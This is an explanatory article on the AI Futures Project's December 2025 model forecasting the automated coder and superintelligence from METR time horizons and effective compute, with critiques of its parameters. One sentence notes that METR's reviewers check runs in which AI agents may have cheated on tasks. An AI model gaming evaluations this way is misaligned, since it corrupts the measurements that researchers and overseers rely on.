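# How the AI Futures Project's December 2025 timelines model works

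## What the model is and the ideas it builds on

The AI Futures Model is a computer simulation that forecasts when AI will take over all the coding at a leading AI company, and how quickly superintelligence (AI far above the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work) would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner released it on 31 December 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group funded by donations and grants. In April 2025 the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, along with an earlier set of forecasting models. The AI Futures Model at first gave later dates than the April models, with full automation of coding arriving roughly three to five years later. Its authors have since moved their forecasts earlier.

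The release consisted of a post, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and an interactive website where anyone can change the model's parameters and see the effect on the forecast dates. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 33 parameters in its note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which offers an alternative model with eight. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo each run the simulation with their own values and then adjust the result by judgement.

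### Compute, software and time horizons

Training an AI system means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at an older forecast. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, puts the output of one Nvidia H100 chip at roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so a single chip would need more than three years to train GPT-3.

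Developers also find ways to get the same result with less compute, such as better network designs or cleaner training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute. A software improvement shifts the curve to the left, because each level of capability requires less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Software efficiency is the accumulated gain since some base date. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that methods at the base date needed, software efficiency is 10.

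Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of training compute a developer would need to match today's systems with the methods of the base date. Astral Codex Ten reports that training compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown nearly elevenfold a year.

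The AI Futures Model uses effective compute as its main measure of AI capability, which is a large simplification. The *GATE* paper, which uses the same measure, acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, although an improvement may be worth more at one scale of training than at another. It also acknowledges that it leaves out the supply and quality of data. The AI Futures Model leaves out data too, and implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the forecast dates slightly later.

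Effective compute also doesn't directly measure what work an AI can do, so the model uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon works the same way. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. They estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that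 the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. According to METR, the human times are closer to those of a freelancer who has never seen the project than to those of an employee who knows it well.

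### Timelines, takeoff and Monte Carlo simulation

A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach some milestone, while a takeoff forecast predicts how long AI will then take to reach a much higher level. One does not determine the other. A forecaster may expect full coding automation in 2035 and superintelligence three months later, or full coding automation in 2028 and superintelligence a decade later. Forecasters also measure takeoff between different points. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project measures it from full coding automation to superintelligence, so its takeoff times are not directly comparable to Davidson's.

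Since nobody knows the right value for most parameters, the authors give each one a range, with some values more likely than others. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from every range, runs the model, records the date of each milestone, and repeats the process many times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's model, summarises 10,000 such runs. The output is a spread of dates, and the median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. In Davidson's model, the median takeoff for the general economy lasted 2.9 years, but a tenth of the runs took 0.8 years or less and another tenth took more than 12.5.

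A spread like this reflects only the uncertainty the modellers put into the ranges. If the model omits something important, every run omits it, which is one reason Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the results by hand.

### From brains to benchmarks

Forecasting AI from compute is an old idea. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, projected when computers would match that number, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

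Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report improved on this by estimating the compute needed to *train* such a system rather than to run it. Cotra had no direct evidence, so the report averaged several guesses from biology. One was based on the computation in a human brain, and another on the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra also reserved 10% of the probability in case all these guesses were far too low. The report then projected the growth of effective compute to estimate when it would reach the requirement, with a median of about 2050.

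That date now looks too late. Cotra's forecast of spending on chips held up well, but the estimate of algorithmic progress was too low. It relied on one study of image classifiers and came out at about 30% a year, when the later figure was 200%. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year against an expected 3.6-fold. Although the structure of the forecast was sound, one bad estimate moved the answer by some twenty years. Any model of this family, including the AI Futures Model, carries the same risk.

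Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 kept Cotra's training requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of research speeds up the research that produces better AI. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the simulation, crossing that gap took about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five once AI could automate research and other work. Davidson got a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a professional can), ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same training requirement. When Crox reran the model with newer growth figures, the model gave 2030.

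Epoch AI's GATE, from March 2025, places a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. Investment buys compute, the resulting AI automates tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Between a lower and an upper threshold, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. With median parameters, GATE reaches AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project, but Epoch AI warns users that such outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

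The AI Futures Project had less earlier work to build on for takeoff. The main quantitative attempt it cites is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden. They consider AI that improves its own software with no additional compute, and estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden worked mainly from trends in efficiency. The AI Futures Project centres its takeoff model on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results, because it expects improvements in taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

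The AI Futures Model keeps effective compute and the research feedback from these predecessors, but it doesn't use the human brain to estimate how much effective compute advanced AI needs. The authors argue that by 2025 there was better evidence for that estimate, because one could measure AI systems on hard tasks and extend the trend. They chose METR's time horizon as the best benchmark for this purpose. They thought expert surveys were unreliable, since one from 2023 put the median at 2047 or 2116 depending on how the question defined the milestone. Extrapolating the revenue of AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The authors give that some weight in their personal forecasts, but revenue trends change often and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

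Forecasting from a benchmark instead of the brain still requires guessing how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo wondered in the post whether the answer was a month or a hundred years. The trend may also not last. The authors' rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already run, which covers the next several years but not the 2050s, which some of their simulations reach. Kokotajlo also feared that METR would stop measuring by 2027, since longer tasks cost more to build and to time. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Still, a trend in what AI systems can do is closer to what the authors want to forecast than an estimate of how much computation a brain does.

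### The feedback loop and the three stages

The simulation follows the leading AI company through time. Its core is a feedback loop in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. When effective compute rises, the company's AI systems can do a larger share of its coding, and do it more efficiently, so engineers set up experiments faster. The number of experiments grows by less than the coding output because each experiment also needs chips, and the company has a limited number of them. Higher effective compute also improves the AI's research taste, so the company gets more out of each experiment. More experiments and better-chosen ones increase the research effort, which raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute.

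The loop does not automatically produce runaway growth, for two reasons. First, ideas get harder to find, so each further gain in software efficiency takes more research than the one before. Second, the company's chip stock and human workforce are set by input projections, so AI progress in the simulation does not increase them. The AI Futures Model is narrower in this respect than Davidson's model or GATE, in which AI also speeds up hardware research and economic growth. Lifland thinks leaving out these effects makes some of the simulated takeoffs too slow.

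The model uses the same equations throughout a run, but the run has three stages, defined by what AI has taken over. In the first, automating coding, AI does a growing share of the programming until an Automated Coder could replace the company's entire coding staff. METR's trend sets the date for this stage and has no direct role afterwards. The second stage, automating research taste, lasts until a Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in taste, at which point the company no longer needs people for its software research. The length of this stage depends on how much the faster coding speeds up research overall, how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

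In the third stage, called the intelligence explosion, AI improves AI without human researchers. If gains in research taste outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last, and some runs reach superintelligence within months. In other runs the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after the company gets more chips.

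## The milestones from automated coder to superintelligence

The model tracks five milestones, three for AI research and two for cognitive work in general.

| Milestone | Short definition |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Is an AC and also matches the best human researcher in research taste |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Is far above the best human researcher, by a "twice the gap" rule |
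| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equals or beats the leading human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is far above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by the same rule |

Each of these has a more exact version, usually in the form of a thought experiment.

### Replacing the coding staff

An AI is an automated coder (AC) if, using 5% of the compute of today's leading AI company, it could replace all of the company's human coders and code as fast as they would without AI. Coding covers all the work of implementing experiments and building the infrastructure for them, but not research taste.

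The 5% limit rules out an AI that could do the work only by using most of the chips the company needs for training and experiments. Setting the test in the present day keeps the standard fixed. Otherwise, the staff to replace and the compute available would both change as the company grew.

Engineers at AI companies no longer work without AI, so the human side of the comparison is hypothetical. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says to ignore the trouble engineers would have removing AI from their workflows. Without that condition, an AI could pass the test merely because they had forgotten how to work without AI.

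Human coders are still useful after the AC milestone. An AC has to handle every kind of coding task, including the ones AI is worst at, and Lifland expects that by then it will be much better than people at most of the others. A company with both can give its people the few tasks where the AI is weak and get far more done than either could alone. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies engineers' output, is about 32 at the AC milestone in the model's median case. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 20, because the model leaves out some of the ways AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks.

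But a reader of that update pointed out that high uplift doesn't show that an AC has arrived. If AI makes engineers 30 times faster but can do nothing without them, a company that fires its engineers gets no code.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the milestone more simply as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is roughly the same comparison without the compute budget.

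A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company will ever face this choice. Either option would probably leave the company so far behind its rivals that it went out of business, so imagining the outcome couldn't settle a disagreement about whether AC had arrived. The reader also expected a long gap between when losing the engineers would be a catastrophe and when the company has already let them go because they weren't worth their pay. One author acknowledged these weaknesses but replied that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader proposed watching for when spending on AI reaches some fraction of the payroll. That would be easier to observe, but a company could spend heavily on AI that still depended on its engineers.

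The ambiguity causes few problems in the simulation, which can calculate the AI's output and the humans' output separately. It matters more for checking the forecasts, since people may disagree for months or years about whether the milestone has been reached.

### Matching the best researchers

The SAR test also takes place at a present-day company. The AI's research taste must be as good as that of a human research staff whose members were all as skilled as the company's best researcher. This is a higher standard than the AC's, which is the company's actual coding staff.

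The SAR gets 1% of the company's compute for thinking up and selecting experiments. It must also qualify as an AC, with the AC's 5% budget for coding. The coding budget is larger because companies currently spend more human labour on coding.

Every SAR is an AC, so the SAR milestone can't come before AC, but the two can arrive together. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave a 15% chance that the first AI to reach their older, stricter coding milestone would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to it. One of their reasons was that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI.

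### Twice the gap

The next milestone, the SIAR, must be much better than the best human researcher. Research taste has no natural unit, so the AI Futures Project measures the difference against the spread of ability among human researchers. The gap between a SIAR and the company's top researcher must be twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one.

To measure these gaps, the AI Futures Project first converts the AI's capability into a percentile, the share of human researchers it outperforms. A real company has too few researchers for this, because a percentile among them can't distinguish between AIs that outperform them all. The project therefore imagines drawing an unlimited number of further researchers from the process that produced the company's staff, for example by sampling from parallel Earths.

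They then turn the percentile *p* into a score *s* using the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, written Φ⁻¹:

s = Φ⁻¹(p)

The score is the number of standard deviations above the median at which someone at that percentile stands on a bell curve. The median researcher scores 0, a researcher at the 84th percentile scores about 1, and one at the 97.7th scores about 2. The rule for a SIAR is then:

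s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

The model places the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, or the best in a thousand, which gives a score of about 3.1, with the median at 0. A SIAR must exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median, so it needs a score of about 3.1 + (2 × 3.1) = 9.3. It has the same compute budget as a SAR and must also be an AC.

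A score of 9.3 is far above any that could be observed in people. On a bell curve, roughly one draw in 10^20 is that high. If every parallel Earth had one AI company with a thousand researchers, it would take more than 100 quadrillion Earths to expect one researcher at that level.

Within the human range, the score expresses rank. A researcher at +2 outperforms 97.7% of colleagues, but that doesn't make them twice as good as one at +1. Likewise, a SIAR's score is three times the top researcher's, but that doesn't make it three times as good. At 9.3 even the rank is hypothetical, because it depends on how the distribution of ability would continue beyond anyone who has been observed. Human brains have physical limits, and if no possible human researcher could match the AI, its percentile would be 100%, its score would be infinite, and the rule would stop working.

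The score is better read as an extrapolation. It lies beyond the best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. How much an AI with that score would achieve depends on a separate assumption about how much more value each experiment yields per standard deviation of taste.

The SIAR threshold also depends on the size of the reference group, so a company would raise it just by hiring more people. It would fall to about 7 if the top researcher were the best in a hundred, and rise to about 11 if the top researcher were the best in ten thousand.

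### From research to all cognitive work

TED-AI is the model's version of AGI. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term "AGI" because people define it in so many ways, but the AGI dates in its 2026 updates are dates for TED-AI.

Under the exact definition, an AI is a TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the present-day United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of them at once, because there might not be enough chips to run that many copies. But it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI-relevant compute, which rules out a system that needs too much compute to replace workers at that scale. The test covers only remote jobs, so an AI can pass without robots to do physical work.

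This differs slightly from the short definition. An AI could conceivably automate 95% of remote jobs and still fall short of the best people in several fields, because many of those jobs don't require a top expert. Another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog complained that "virtually all cognitive tasks" is a useless definition unless someone specifies "virtually", because the last few percent may be much harder than the rest. The 95% figure only partly addresses this, because it counts jobs, and a single hard task can prevent the full automation of a job made up mostly of easy ones.

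ASI has the same set-up but a higher standard. The AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, again measured in standard deviations.

Using the actual median professional would make this standard uneven across occupations, because some admit only people who have survived years of selection, while others take almost anyone. Large occupations also tend to have more exceptional people at the top than small ones. The model therefore uses the median performer there would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task. Nobody could assemble this comparison group, but using it removes the difference in group size that affects the SIAR threshold.

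The simulation models TED-AI and ASI less precisely than the thought experiments describe them. It tracks coding and research taste, but not skill at law, accounting or the other jobs in the test, and it uses research taste as a stand-in for general ability. One parameter sets how far an AI's research taste must exceed a SAR's before the model counts it as a TED-AI, measured in units of the gap between the median and the top researcher. A SIAR is two of these units beyond a SAR by definition, but the distance to TED-AI is a guess.

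The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this translation from research ability to general ability is very rough. If companies trained their systems mainly to do AI research, other skills could lag well behind, and the model would predict TED-AI too early. For this reason, and because they require more years of extrapolation, the TED-AI and ASI dates deserve less confidence than the AC date.

### The older superhuman coder

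The April 2025 model forecast a different coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined it as an AI whose agents complete coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, again on 5% of its compute.

If a company has 500 engineers, an AC has to match their combined output. An SC has to match 15,000 engineers, each as good as the best of the 500 and working at 30 times normal speed. Even ignoring the difference in skill, the SC has to do 900 times as much labour as the AC with the same share of the company's chips.

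An AI can therefore be an AC well before it is an SC. In the simpler of their two forecasting methods, Lifland and Jurkovic added a delay for the SC's speed and cost requirements, with a median of four months and an 80% range from half a month to two and a half years. On speed and cost, the December model requires only that an AC keep up with the existing staff on its 5% budget.

Comparing an SC date from April with an AC date from December therefore understates how much the forecast moved. Lifland's median went from 2030 for SC to 2032 for AC. Because AC is the easier milestone, the delay for the same milestone must have been longer than two years.

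The research milestones kept their names, but their definitions changed too. In April, the SAR and the SIAR also had to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the human researchers, but the December versions dropped this requirement. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland also measured the "twice the gap" rule in doublings of the value of a researcher's labour, instead of standard deviations. If the top researcher's work was worth four times the median researcher's, the top researcher was two doublings above the median, and a SIAR had to be four doublings above the top researcher, or 64 times the median. The two versions of the rule agree if each standard deviation of skill multiplies value by the same factor, as the December model roughly assumes for research taste within the human range.

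To compare the two models on equal terms, the authors also calculated when the December model would reach the old SC milestone.

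## Using the time-horizon trend to date the automated coder

The model estimates when the automated coder (AC) will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon the forecaster thinks an AI would need to replace a company's coding staff. Three parameters largely determine the date: the horizon's present doubling time, the horizon an AC needs, and a factor that makes each doubling easier or harder than the one before. Changing the last factor alone can move the date by two decades.

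### METR's curve and trend line

METR takes its tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and adds shorter ones of its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, used 66 of these short tasks. The people timed on the tasks average about five years of relevant experience. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Some tasks have no reliable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check instead. Each AI agent gets six attempts at every task, and human reviewers examine runs in which it may have cheated.

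METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The chance *p* that an agent completes a task that takes a human time *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/k). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, so *k* was about 0.8. The AI Futures Model uses the 80% horizon, so it starts from a much lower number than the 50% figure METR usually emphasizes.

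METR plots the horizons of leading systems against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either for systems released between early 2019 and March 2025.

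### From release dates to effective compute

The model relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Extending METR's trend line by date would mean assuming that everything driving the trend keeps growing at the same pace. The AI Futures Project expects the pace to change, because growth in compute and staff may slow while AI speeds up research.

Halstead explained the procedure in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong copy of the December post. The simulation first runs with human researchers only, which gives the effective compute at each date. Matching these values by date with the horizons on METR's trend line shows how the horizon grows with effective compute. The model extends this relation to find the effective compute at which the horizon reaches the AC requirement. The full simulation, in which AI contributes to the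 research, then determines when the company reaches that level.

Effective compute has recently grown roughly elevenfold a year, which means it triples about every 5.5 months. A time horizon that doubles every 5.5 months therefore doubles each time effective compute triples. If compute growth slowed until tripling took a year, the horizon would also take a year to double.

The model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, so any other estimate of that amount could replace it. Halstead wanted to use other methods as well to make the result more robust, but the team didn't have time before the launch.

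### The present doubling time

In December 2025 the median setting for the doubling time was 5.5 months, between the seven months of METR's long-run trend and the roughly four months that Kokotajlo thought described progress since 2024.

The choice depends on why progress sped up. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. In 2024, AI companies began rapidly increasing the compute they used for it. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of their training compute, it can no longer grow faster than the total, so Kokotajlo expected the trend to fall back towards its long-run average. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated figures, similarly predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before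 2024.

### How long a horizon an AC needs

In December, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder was three years. Lifland's was about 125 years, or 130 in some of the discussion. These are years of human working time, at about 2,000 hours each.

Nobody can measure such horizons, because METR has no tasks anywhere near that long. The AI Futures Project imagines METR's suite extended with similar but much longer tasks, and asks what score an AC would get on it. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who wrote the note on a simpler timelines model, found this hard to interpret. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do so with much less feedback, which would be a far greater achievement.

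Kwa thought that both three years and 125 years were "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste would become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about 125 years and said this was a large part of the reason for choosing a lower figure, but wanted to think about it more. Halstead said 125 years might be reasonable. Another commenter suggested that it makes sense as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which is what experienced employees know about a project but nobody has written down.

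METR's description of its tasks partly supports this defence. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. An AC must handle all of a company's coding, including the messy parts. If the benchmark overstates AI's ability to do such work, an AC needs a longer horizon on it.

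How much longer is unclear. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are two to three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite. It finds that they are around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. METR-style estimates of the 80% time horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same systems and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratio between Lifland's requirement and Kokotajlo's is about the same.

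However, Naam's METR-style estimates are converted from a broader index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon. The internal data therefore support a requirement well above the length of ordinary coding jobs, but they can't show whether it should be three years or 125 years.

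### When each doubling is easier than the last

The remaining parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor (*d*), describes how the effort needed to double the horizon changes with each doubling. If *d* is 1, every doubling requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. If *d* is 0.9, each doubling requires 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. If *d* is above 1, each doubling is harder than the one before.

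The effect is easiest to see if effective compute grows at a constant rate, so that *d* applies to calendar time as well. Let the first doubling take a time *T*. The total time *S* for *n* doublings is then

S = T + dT + d²T + … + dⁿ⁻¹T

Multiplying by *d* gives the same series moved along by one term. Subtracting it from the original cancels everything in between:

S − dS = T − dⁿT

S = T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

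When *d* is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply and the total is *nT*, which grows without limit. When *d* is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total stays below T / (1 − d), and the horizon passes every finite length before that time.

For an illustration, take an 80% horizon of half an hour at the end of 2025. This is a round figure a little above METR's 25 minutes for GPT-5. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 13.6 doublings, and reaching 125 years takes about 18.9. With a first doubling of 5.5 months, the waiting times are:

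| *d* | Three-year horizon | 125-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.2 years | 8.7 years | Never |
| 0.95 | 4.6 years | 5.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.9 | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |

These figures show how the parameters interact, but they are not the model's forecasts, because they leave out the slowing growth of inputs and AI's contribution to research. At *d* = 1, choosing Lifland's requirement over Kokotajlo's adds two and a half years. At 0.9 it adds only about six months, because by then each doubling takes little more than a month. The argument about 125 years therefore matters little to a forecaster who is confident that *d* is well below 1.

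The difference is larger when measured in effective compute. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, a three-year horizon requires about 2.9 million times the late-2025 level with *d* = 1 and about 4,000 times with *d* = 0.9.

The effect on dates can be larger in the full model than in the table. A member of the AI Futures Project tested this on the website in reply to Kwa. Raising *d* to 0.99 moved AC to January 2040. Raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead had almost the same effect. Raising the horizon requirement to the top of its range did not by itself delay AC that long. The full model probably gives later dates than the table because input growth slows. If the company hasn't met the requirement by the early 2030s, it has to do so in years when compute grows more slowly.

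In METR's note on the simpler model, Kwa gives the widest range, finding that *d* alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate *d* precisely, and that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up engineers, could narrow the range. Kwa's own model leaves out the time horizon and assumes no superexponential growth, but still reaches 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. Forecasts of automation in the early 2030s therefore don't all depend on a low *d*, although Kwa's model never reaches the full automation that defines an AC.

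### Exponential or superexponential

Growth with *d* below 1 is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The AI Futures Project's median setting assumes this, mainly for a theoretical reason. On a natural reading, an AI has a horizon of a month if people would rather use it than hire a person for coding tasks much shorter than a month, but would prefer a person for much longer ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no such crossover point, so its horizon is infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such an AI must expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point.

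The AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* adds that people's skill seems to depend little on the length of the task. A good coder can write both short and long programs, and a poor coder can write neither. If AI comes to resemble people in this way, task length should eventually stop mattering much.

The argument doesn't establish when the trend will bend. Horizons could grow exponentially for another decade and then jump. Kokotajlo answers that a forecaster who expects a sudden jump should still be unsure when it will happen. The probability that it has happened by a given date then rises fairly smoothly, which gives a forecast much like that of a smooth superexponential.

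The argument also concerns only how the horizon relates to ability, not how quickly ability improves. If a small gain in ability can take an AI from a horizon of ten years to an infinite one, then very long horizons are easier to reach than they sound, but the coding work at a company is just as hard as before. Kokotajlo partly acknowledged this. Someone who insists on an exponential trend has to interpret the horizon differently, so that even an AI that beats people at everything gets a finite score, and the score an AC needs may then be different too. Kwa's range from 2028 to 2049 comes from changing *d* while keeping the required score fixed. If the required score should change with *d*, a consistent forecaster's uncertainty may be narrower than that.

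Kokotajlo's check has the same limitation. With a pure exponential and all other parameters unchanged, Kokotajlo's version of the model reached AC in 2034, five years later than with the superexponential. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential run reached AC in 2030. The simple formula above gives a similar date, mid-2030, for four months, but for 5.5 months it gives early 2032, two years before the simulation's date of 2034.

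The historical data are less decisive than METR's comparison of curves might suggest. Rearranging the formula for *S* shows how much the horizon has grown after a time *x*. It has multiplied by

(1 − x/L)^(−c), where L = T / (1 − d) and c = ln 2 / ln(1/d)

When *d* is 0.5, *c* is 1 and the curve is a simple hyperbola. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is far more extreme than anything in the table. When *d* is 0.9, *c* is about 6.6 and the curve stays much closer to an exponential for several doublings. The poor fit of a simple hyperbola is therefore good evidence against values of *d* near 0.5, but weak evidence against 0.9.

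The faster growth since 2024 could be a sign of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo thought this plausible but unlikely. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects superexponential growth, and reinforcement learning could explain the speedup instead.

A statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), suggests a further reason for caution. It used results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in time horizons as leading systems passed through the easy range may therefore reflect the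 tasks more than the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which gives no sign so far that doublings get easier as tasks get longer.

### Errors in the horizons themselves

Kokotajlo was "quite nervous" about relying so heavily on METR's trend, partly because, as Kokotajlo understood it, METR tended to use more skilled people when timing humans on the longer tasks. Skilled people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the short tasks had done them too. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the best systems and how fast horizons grow.

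ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to include uncertainty about human times, but had no data to test this bias. The other variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less robust. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

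That pattern is fairly reassuring for the AI Futures Model. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or less than seven months at the December doubling time. A 10% error in the doubling time matters about as much, because it applies to every doubling on the way to AC. The untested bias is more worrying because it could affect the doubling time directly.

The fitted curve causes a different problem. It has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and *k*, so success on long tasks also changes the curve for short ones. If an agent like GPT-5 improved only at long tasks, the new fit might double its 50% horizon to 274 minutes but lower *k* to 0.5. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 25 minutes to 17, even though it had not become worse at any task. Kokotajlo guessed that such effects make little difference in practice, but they matter more for the 80% horizon, which the AC requirement uses, than for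 the 50% one.

Long tasks are also hard to make for reasons other than cost. A METR researcher described a set that METR had developed with Epoch AI, in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a forum post that urged METR to add longer tasks. The new tasks turned out to be less representative than the existing ones, and AI systems had partly mastered them before the set was finished.

### Faster growth and a saturated suite in 2026

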